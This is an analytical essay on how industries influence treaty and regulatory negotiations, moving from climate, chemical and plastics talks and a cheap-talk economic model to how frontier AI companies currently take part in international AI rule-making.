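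The kind of badge lobbyists hold probably matters more than how many lobbyists attend. According to *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026), overflow badges admit holders to private negotiating spaces and areas reserved for governments. Sabido, who campaigns against the practice, found 50 fossil fuel representatives on Italy's badges, up from 12 the year before, and 17 on France's, down from 22. The French group included the chief executive of TotalEnergies. Belgium brought five people from Jan de Nul, an offshore construction company that works on gas projects and installs wind farms. Some researchers would not count them as fossil fuel lobbyists.

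The list of attendees does not show what each person did. An oil company's employee may have come to sell hydrogen or spent the fortnight at a trade stand. The counts also miss people who can have more influence, such as a negotiator with ties to a state oil company or an adviser who works from home. They also weight everyone equally, so Pearlman would have added only one to the total despite his influence.

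### Disclosure and the demand for exclusion

All participants must now disclose their affiliation, but they can still be vague about their connection to the government that brought them. *COP31* (Gulati, 2026) reports an analysis by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which found that 19% of national delegates chose not to state their relationship with whoever nominated them. Including those who called themselves only a "guest", the share was 42%. The climate talks are still more open than the UN's talks on biodiversity. The biodiversity convention removed company affiliations from its list of delegates in 2026, according to *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List* (Sherrington, Carlile and Wear, 2026).

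The companies present themselves as providers of solutions. They own the pipelines, refineries and power stations that any agreement would change, and they employ engineers who know what replacing them would involve. The Paris Agreement also relies heavily on private investment. Shell and BP became more supportive of climate agreements once the Kyoto Protocol allowed countries to trade emissions, and in 2014 a group of large oil companies launched an initiative that promised $1 billion for low-emission technology. But the largest companies still plan to sell oil and gas for decades, so their advice on how fast the world can stop using these fuels deserves the same caution as the CFC makers' estimates once did.

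Kick Big Polluters Out wants the convention to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and protect its decisions from undue influence, much as the tobacco treaty tries to do. De Pryck and colleagues mention a milder proposal, under which organisations could attend only if they had plans to cut their own emissions in line with the agreed goals. Either rule would be easier to apply to a trade association than to a government that owns an oil company, since the convention cannot tell Saudi Arabia whom to send. Governments can, however, restrict their own delegations. The European Commission has kept fossil fuel representatives off its delegation for three years, though it has not promised to continue. Member states weakened the effect by accrediting such representatives themselves. Transparency International's *COP Talks* found that nine of them had accredited 63 for COP30.

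### The same chemical association in the plastics talks

The American Chemistry Council, whose predecessor backed the ban on chemical weapons, has opposed production limits in the UN talks on a plastics treaty. More than 100 countries want the treaty to address how much plastic the world makes. The council says it supports a treaty but wants it to focus on recycling, product design and waste collection. It argues that a production cap would raise prices and push manufacturers towards materials that may do more environmental harm. Some substitutes do have higher emissions. But the council's members make the raw plastic, and a cap would limit their sales directly, which the weapons ban did not. The council's technical knowledge is as useful to negotiators as it was in the weapons talks, but the council now has a large financial reason to steer them away from the most direct limit. Oil-exporting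 states also oppose production limits, and the sessions in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 both ended without a treaty.

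## How reliance on firms' knowledge can bias a treaty, and what limits the bias

Negotiators who need an industry's knowledge, as they do in the plastics talks, have to judge how far its interests will distort the rule.

### A test for capture

George Stigler concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*). Read loosely, this makes almost any rule a firm likes look like capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter objected that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture (cited in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

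A stricter test requires a benchmark for what the public interest demands, a shift in the rule away from that benchmark and towards the industry's position, and evidence that the industry's own action caused the shift.

Suppose independent chemists estimate that a reporting threshold of 1 ton would catch any dangerous diversion of a chemical at a reasonable cost. A treaty's first draft uses that threshold, but the final text raises it to 10 tons. That meets the first two parts of the test. To meet the third, an investigator might look for a paper in which a company asked for 10 tons and a delegation that proposed the figure soon afterwards. The investigator would also have to rule out other causes, such as a government asking for the same number to keep inspectors away from its military laboratories.

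The hardest part of testing for capture is choosing a benchmark, because people disagree about the public interest, and anyone who chooses a benchmark after reading the final text can pick one that gives the answer they want. An estimate of the public interest that disinterested people made before the bargaining is better. The states' own mandate can also serve as a benchmark, but mandates are often vague. For example, the mandate for the biological weapons protocol did not settle how far to weaken compliance measures to protect commercial secrets.

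Not every change that a firm obtains is capture. If a company correctly warns that a sampling rule would ruin a production line, changing the rule may bring it closer to the public interest. Firms and the public can also want the same thing, as when the chemical associations offered random inspections in 1991.

Information capture, a term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes an advantage that well-resourced participants gain from the volume of technical material they submit. A delegate who spends two minutes on each page of a 3,000-page submission needs 100 hours to read it. A small delegation doesn't have that much time, so it will probably rely on the summary, which the company wrote. This can lead to capture in the strict sense even if no one lies, but it would be hard to prove, because each page may be accurate and even useful.

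### What a firm can credibly say

Even a delegate with unlimited time has to decide how much to believe firms' claims. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem mathematically. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

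Suppose negotiators must choose a reporting threshold on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most lenient). The right threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Only the firm knows where it lies, but everybody knows that the firm wants a threshold higher than the right one by b. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the threshold chosen and the one it wanted, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

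If b is 0.1, the firm cannot credibly give an exact figure. If negotiators believed it, the firm would say 0.4 when it knew the right value was 0.3. Once negotiators learned to subtract 0.1, the firm would say 0.5, and soon the figure would mean nothing.

The firm can, however, credibly say whether the right value is below or above a certain cut-off, c. Negotiators who hear "below" know that the value lies between 0 and c, and their best choice is the midpoint, c/2. If they hear "above", their best choice is (1 + c)/2. A firm that knows the value is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise firms just to one side of the cut-off would lie. That firm wants c + b, so c + b must be halfway between the negotiators' two choices:

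c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

Subtracting c/2 and b from each side leaves c/2 = 1/4 − b, so c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and negotiators choose 0.15 if the firm says "below" and 0.65 if it says "above". A firm that knows the right value is 0.29 wants 0.39, which is 0.24 from 0.15 and 0.26 from 0.65, so it does best by truthfully saying "below". If the right value is 0.31, the firm wants 0.41, which is closer to 0.65, so it does best by truthfully saying "above".

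When the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, choosing the midpoint gives an expected squared error of L²/12. Without advice, L is 1 and the error is about 0.083. With the firm's advice, the true value lies in a range of length 0.3 30% of the time and in a range of length 0.7 the other 70%, so the error is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. Advice from a firm that everyone knows to be biased therefore reduces the expected squared error by more than 60%.

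The firm can credibly say more when its interests are closer to the public's, which means a smaller b. A third message becomes credible when b is below 1/12. With b = 0.05, the firm can distinguish values below 0.13, values between 0.13 and 0.47, and values above 0.47, and the error falls to 0.016. At b = 0.25, the cut-off between two messages reaches 0, and at that value or higher the negotiators learn nothing from the firm. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formulas.

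These figures assume that the firm and the negotiators settle on the most informative stable outcome. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that both sides prefer that outcome in this example. But there is always another stable outcome, in which negotiators ignore the firm, so it has no reason to say anything useful.

### When the bias shifts the rule

In this example, negotiators allow for the firm's interest, so the threshold is not too lenient on average. They choose 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as the average of the right values. But they lose precision. The firm loses from this too, and would be better off if it could make negotiators believe a more exact answer.

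The rule shifts in the firm's favour if negotiators underestimate b. Suppose they think b is 0.1, but it is really 0.2 because the firm has undisclosed plans. The firm will now say "above" whenever the right value is higher than 0.2, and the average threshold rises to 0.55. In this model, capture depends on both the firm's superior knowledge and the negotiators' mistake about its interests.

Negotiators could reduce the error further by letting the firm set the threshold. It would always choose one 0.1 too high, giving a squared error of 0.01. A ceiling of 0.9 on the firm's choice would lower the error slightly more, to about 0.0087. Jain and Roy likewise find that capping an expert's discretion works well when the conflict of interest is small. But the threshold would nearly always favour the firm. Squared error also gives equal weight to thresholds that are too lenient and too strict by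 the same amount, which is a poor assumption for nerve agents.

The model has one firm, one number, one round of talk and one decision-maker, whereas a real treaty negotiation involves many states that disagree with one another. The firm in the model also has no reputation to protect and always knows the right answer. The exact figures depend on the assumption that all values are equally likely, but the basic result, that a firm reveals only a range, does not. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) identifies errors in the original proof but confirms the theorem.

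Negotiating more than one clause can help the negotiators. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell either of two products and doesn't care which. The buyer can't rely on the seller's praise of either product, but the seller can credibly say which one suits the buyer better, and this raises the chance of a purchase from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a delegate might learn more by asking a company which of two sampling rules would expose more of its secrets than by asking how harmful each would be. This works less well if the company has another reason to prefer one of the rules.

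### Checkable claims and opposed experts

Negotiators can learn much more when a firm can prove what it says. Suppose the firm can withhold evidence of the right threshold but cannot fake it. If negotiators took silence to mean an average value, 0.5, a firm that could prove a higher, laxer value would do so. Only firms with values of 0.5 or less would then stay silent, so negotiators should assume a lower value for them. That would give the remaining firms with the highest values a reason to speak, and the same reasoning would repeat down the scale until negotiators took silence as a sign that the strictest threshold was right.

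This reasoning requires negotiators to know that the firm has the evidence and to draw an unfavourable conclusion from its silence. In practice, a firm can say that it never took the relevant measurements. It can also publish one accurate study that favours it and withhold four that do not.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker who isn't especially suspicious can still reach the right answer by hearing from parties with opposed interests. If both sides have the evidence, one of them gains by producing it whenever the decision-maker is about to make a mistake. Telephone companies and film studios came close to this situation in the 1996 copyright talks, since both understood how networks copy data.

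Experts with opposing biases can help even if nobody can check what they say. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) analyze a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

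A delegate who hears from twenty companies with the same interest may learn no more than they would from hearing only the most moderate one. On CFCs, a delegate could learn a good deal by comparing DuPont with ICI, because the two were backing different substitutes. But rebuttal is harder at most conferences because observers have no right to answer the next speaker. Opposed firms may also stop correcting each other once they strike a deal, as they did over American copyright law.

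### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of industry influence come from the United States, where federal agencies publish proposed rules and anyone may comment on them. Tran and colleagues review this research. Early studies found little sign that business comments had undue influence. Later studies, with more data, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had a disproportionate effect on the final rules. But computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found, at best, a weak link between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained.

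Counting how often agencies cite a comment would exaggerate its influence. In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record to defend in court.

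Tran and colleagues examined the supply of evidence instead. They collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 American agencies. They removed duplicates, very short comments and some other files, which left 2,664 of 13,698. They then used language models to extract every source that a comment cited, and tested the results against about 100 documents they had marked by hand.

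In comments of the same length, companies cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies, which suggests that firms leave the formal argument to their associations.

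Commenters of every type cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and ten of the 38 were companies, while 13 were civil society groups. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This is a fair reading of the citations, but citations are a poor measure of what firms know. A company describing its own production line has no source to cite, yet regulators lack this kind of information. Companies might also put long technical reports in supplementary attachments, which the researchers left out. And because many of the proposals never became rules, they could not test what effect the evidence had.

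Treaty talks are harder to study this way because drafts and company suggestions often stay private. The nearest equivalent in the review is a 2021 study in which Kathrin Lauber and colleagues examined international consultations on diet-related and other chronic diseases. They found that the food industry cited its own evidence more often than other participants did.

### How well the remedies work

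A trial at a real site replaces some of a firm's unsupported claims with facts. A trial that showed only whether the right threshold was above or below 0.5 would reduce the error from 0.083 to 0.021, which is more than the firm's advice would reduce it at b = 0.1. If negotiators then consulted the firm, the error would fall to about 0.015. These figures assume an honest trial. If a company chooses the plant and prepares the staff, the result is partly the company's own claim. The chemical trial inspections were most convincing when someone had a reason to find a weakness, as the engineer at Monsanto's plant did.

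Independent technical staff can be useful without knowing as much as the firm. In the example, a secretariat chemist whose estimates were typically off by 0.17 would serve negotiators slightly better than a perfectly informed firm with b = 0.1. Such staff can also read the 3,000 pages, which makes them the best defence against information capture. But their knowledge goes out of date, and some may hope to work for the industry later. They also add much less if they only pass on what firms tell them. Economists have worked out the most that a neutral go-between could help by deliberately blurring the firm's messages. At b = 0.1, the error would fall only from 0.031 to 0.030.

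Disclosure helps negotiators estimate b, but it can also make their decisions less accurate. If the firm in the earlier example revealed that its b was 0.2 and not 0.1, the average threshold would return from 0.55 to 0.5. But negotiators would believe less of what the firm said, and their expected squared error would rise from about 0.046 to 0.061. Jain and Roy cite other research in which hiding an adviser's bias can help the listener, though for a different reason. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it stops the systematic shift towards the firm, but negotiators will probably then need another source of facts.

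The order in which negotiators collect information can also matter. Jain and Roy consider a manager who wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. If headquarters first publishes an exact forecast of demand, the manager can credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after bad news, but none after good news. In their main example, a vaguer forecast works better, allowing four distinctions or two, depending on the news. The benefit is modest, at most about 10% of the loss. But a treaty body could have the same problem if it published an optimistic forecast of the market for a chemical just before asking the chemical's makers how strict the limit should be.

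Excluding firms altogether, as the tobacco treaty nearly does, does the least harm when their interests are furthest from the negotiators'. If b, the gap between those interests, is 0.25 or more, negotiators lose nothing by ignoring a firm's unsupported claims, though they may still want to compel it to hand over its records.

Later revision limits how long a mistake lasts, whether or not a firm caused it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives the recent example of proposed AI rules, many of which applied only to models above a set threshold. Such thresholds would have missed some of the most advanced systems, because the drafters had not anticipated models trained to reason at length. But as *Law Proofing the Future* describes, procedural requirements can pile up until agencies avoid updating their rules at all, while the old rules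 protect established companies. Each review also gives firms another chance to lobby. It is probably safest to have a concession expire unless the firm proves that it still needs it.

### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol combines several of these remedies. Its parties must review the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. The technology panel first reported in 1989 and, after a merger in 1990, became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Its committees cover particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire-fighting.

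Many of the experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals, while others come from governments, universities and consultancies. All serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The panel can say what is technically and economically feasible, but only the parties can change the limits.

In 1989 the panel concluded that industry could cut its use of the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. The 1987 treaty had required only a 50% cut. In 1990 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. The panel's finding contributed to these decisions, as did scientific evidence that damage to the ozone layer was getting worse. The finding gave governments a source other than the producers for judging whether such dates were possible.

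The panel's members had different interests. Companies that used CFCs but did not make them, such as those that cleaned circuit boards with them, had no sales to protect, and they wanted substitutes quickly once a ban looked likely. They could also test the alternatives in their own factories. Some electronics companies found that they could solder boards in a way that made cleaning unnecessary.

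The committee on halons, the gases used in some fire extinguishers, included fire-protection specialists, who knew how fire crews used the gas, which an outsider could hardly have known. They pointed out that far more halon escaped in tests, training and leaks than in fighting fires. Owners could therefore reduce most of these emissions and still put out as many fires, and could refill important systems with gas from old ones. Developed countries stopped producing halons at the end of 1993, two years before they stopped producing CFCs.

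Industry employees may serve on the panel, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Under terms of reference that the parties adopted in 2012, members must disclose relevant interests, such as their employment and funding, and may have to withdraw from a discussion in which they have a conflict. Members serve terms of up to four years, which the parties can renew. These rules help others judge a member's bias, but they do not ensure that the panel has an opposing expert when an industry is united.

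The system worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that growers put into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, except for "critical uses". To get an exemption, a government had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market. A committee of the panel reviewed each request, and the parties made the final decision.

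Claims about methyl bromide were much harder to check than claims about circuit boards. A substitute that worked on a Spanish farm might fail in California, where the soil, pests and pesticide rules were different. Growers and their governments held much of the evidence. The term "economically feasible" was also vague, since it did not specify how much profit a grower could be expected to lose.

For 2005, the United States requested exemptions under the Montreal Protocol for an amount of methyl bromide equal to about 39% of its 1991 use. Other governments and environmental groups thought this far too much for a chemical that was supposed to be phased out by then. The parties held a special meeting in March 2004 to settle the dispute and allowed about 35%, or some 8,900 metric tons. New production could supply an amount equal to at most 30% of 1991 use, and the rest had to come from stocks.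 Critics worried that some members of the committee reviewing the requests had ties to growers or to the chemical's makers, while American officials complained that the committee did not explain its cuts well enough. The parties revised the committee's working procedures later that year.

Whether this was capture depends on the benchmark. The treaty's own standard allowed exemptions, and no single substitute could replace methyl bromide everywhere, so the growers' warnings had some basis. The United States clearly pressed its growers' case, but governments set the final amount by bargaining, and better conflict-of-interest rules for the committee could not have prevented that. The strongest evidence that the growers overstated their needs is that the exemptions later shrank almost every year, with the last one for American strawberry growers covering 2016.

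Each exemption for methyl bromide lasted only a year, so growers had to keep producing new field results to justify another. The treaty set no end date for using methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods under quarantine rules, and that use continues.

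## How frontier AI developers take part in international rule-making now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no treaty to advise on comparable to the Montreal Protocol, whose technology panel advises on limits that states have already agreed. As of early December 2026, no states appear to be negotiating a binding agreement on frontier AI. The companies talk to national leaders, sign voluntary pledges and lobby their home governments, but they have had very little treaty text to work on.

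### Proposals for a treaty

Singapore has come closest to proposing an AI treaty. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that such a treaty would set principles and create institutions, as the climate convention did. Türkiye's president made a similar call. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development, partly because of the "huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models.

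Five days earlier, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had issued a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Garekar describes this as a call for binding oversight, but the text does not contain the word "binding". The leaders did call on companies to make testing before release "mandatory", but companies cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

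The US and China agreed in September to start their own AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements that they will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the dialogue had begun. The dialogue could lead to a treaty, but neither government has promised one.

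China has also gathered signatures for a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so the agreement seems to create an organisation without placing limits on any AI model.

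Companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories and reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms. The participants also pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks means of enforcement. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), explains that companies are involved because no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

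A company that signs a pledge accepts its wording but may not have helped write it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That would give companies another year to lobby over the content of those standards.

### The lunch at Évian

The companies' most prominent meeting with heads of government was a closed lunch on 17 June 2026, during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended with executives from Meta, Salesforce, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Italy's Domyn, India's Sarvam AI and Japan's Sakana AI. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury.

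Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He also proposed trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. The reported exclusion concerned trade, so it is unclear whether China could have joined the coalition's other work. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead.

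This account comes from people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. Altman's request is better documented, because OpenAI described it in a briefing. He wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of risks and give countries a place to cooperate.

The lunch produced no binding commitments, and several accounts called it a conversation rather than a negotiation. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' final texts did not even mention the G7's own voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, which officials had updated in May. The United States had launched Pax Silica, the group of countries it leads on chip supply chains, six months before the lunch. Ten more partners joined at a summit the week after the lunch, but given the timing, Amodei can claim little credit.

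Five days before the lunch, the American government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards, and Anthropic had disabled both worldwide. This gave the company good reason to be helpful to Washington. It may also have hoped that agreed international standards would be more predictable than sudden orders from one government.

### Three plans and a joint standards body

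By mid-July, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) finds in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they largely agreed. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They also wanted the United States to be in charge.

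Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release outright. Hassabis preferred a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision.

In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for an AI standards body. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies had begun talking before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that the funding would "likely mostly come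 from industry", because large-scale testing needs highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

That is a fair description of the cost, but a body that depends on the companies it tests may hesitate to fail them. A compulsory levy would reduce this risk, because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad result. Who writes the tests matters just as much. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, who had also been at the Évian lunch, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting the leading companies decide what they are. Cohere competes with those companies, and both its complaint and their interest in the rules are partly commercial.

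So far, the three companies have only discussed creating the body. If it were created and other governments adopted its tests, the companies would have written part of an international standard without taking part in a treaty negotiation.

### Access at the United Nations

Companies can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but there is no text for them to draft. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states, companies, civil society groups and academics. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", in which participants exchange practices and discuss scientific reports.

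Companies could also send written comments during six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments have no frontier developers to regulate and most urgently need computing power and trained staff, so the difference in rankings does not mean that companies care more about safety than governments do.

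Camelli and de Mooij argue that companies need to be included because they control most of the models, data and computing power. They also warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages give them political influence. They propose that the dialogue prepare a framework for evaluating frontier models, which governments could then negotiate. That would give companies much more to influence. But some participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues found the Geneva talks abstract. The dialogue also currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

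Executives also serve alongside heads of state on a separate UN-linked body, the AI for Good Global Commission. The ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, launched it in July with about 44 members, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and James Manyika of Google. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Membership gives these companies regular contact with national leaders, but on a subject that has little to do with limits on their models.

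### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, though it is not specifically about frontier models. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used.

Companies, civil society groups and academics took part in the Council of Europe's committee on AI as observers. But in January 2023 the Brussels news site Euractiv reported that the committee had moved the drafting to a smaller group, open only to states that might join the treaty. The United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. The change excluded both companies and their critics from the drafting group, but observers could still comment on drafts in the full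 committee, and a company could still advise its own government in private.

The negotiators' main dispute about companies was whether the treaty should cover them. Article 3 applies the treaty's duties to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the same duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

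Suppose a public hospital and a private employer use the same AI model to screen people. The treaty's duties cover the hospital's use of the model. A government could address the risks at the private employer through other measures, such as a voluntary code, and argue that this was enough. Rights groups and the EU's data protection supervisor criticised the text's weak treatment of the private sector before states adopted it. Supporters of the flexible clause could reply that it allowed countries with very different laws to join, including the United States, which signed on the first day.

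The treaty also excludes activities that protect national security, and most research on systems not yet available for use. The research exception matters particularly for frontier developers, which may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Both exceptions suited companies, but governments had their own reasons to want them. Because the drafting group was closed, it is hard to trace either exception to a company's request.

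In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) finds the same caution in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. States committed to bringing their digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

### The unpublished White House framework

Domestic rules offer more evidence of what frontier developers want, and the United States may well bring its own to any future treaty talks. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing and allowed officials to keep secret the tests used to decide which models qualify.

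On 4 August, the White House discussed its AI framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. A source familiar with the meeting said that only a handful of companies attended.

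The framework reportedly covers "closed" models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. The source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials also reportedly asked for models that were as close to release as possible. That spares companies from handing over unfinished work, but it means officials may not see a model until its developer has been using it for some time. In return, the companies apparently accepted limits on their staff's access during the review.

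Smaller companies worried that customers would prefer models with the government's approval, and those that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, also objected to the secrecy and called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime".

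The episode shows that large developers will accept a government review if it is short, voluntary and late. It is less clear what they asked for, because officials spent two months developing the framework and the companies' comments are not public.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further than commenting and circulated a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have required no licence for the outside evaluators who test models, and it would have overridden some state laws.

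Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The bill is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's public plan. An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new airliner is safe before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's bill would instead have required the government to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence that the developer largely held. Anthropic may have thought that a stricter bill could not pass, and a company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to have written one. But the difference is a good reason to judge a developer by the clauses it drafts as well as by its leader's speeches. Chesterman observes more generally that technology companies accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

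### The antitrust obstacle

Chemical companies could bring a common position to Geneva through their trade associations. Frontier developers face a legal risk if they take a common position on the speed of AI development, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

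Several executives can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will need better evidence of an agreement than those statements. The private talks about a standards body might interest them, although agreeing on how to test models is different from agreeing to build them more slowly.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect useful exchanges of warnings about dangerous models, but also the kind of cartel Gomez described.

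Since 1961, the US Supreme Court has generally protected competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. In 1983 an appeals court extended this protection to lobbying foreign governments, so frontier developers could probably submit a joint proposal for a treaty. Jointly trying to influence a private standards body is riskier. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's widely used safety code.

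This gives developers that want a slowdown a reason to ask for a treaty instead of arranging the slowdown among themselves. If Congress passed a law to carry out a treaty limiting training, each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

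## What frontier AI developers could contribute to drafting an AI treaty

A treaty limiting the training of frontier AI models would have to define which models it covers, require declarations and inspections, protect companies' secrets, make companies report accidents, and allow for later changes. Developers know more than anyone about most of these subjects, and nearly all their advice would affect their own business.

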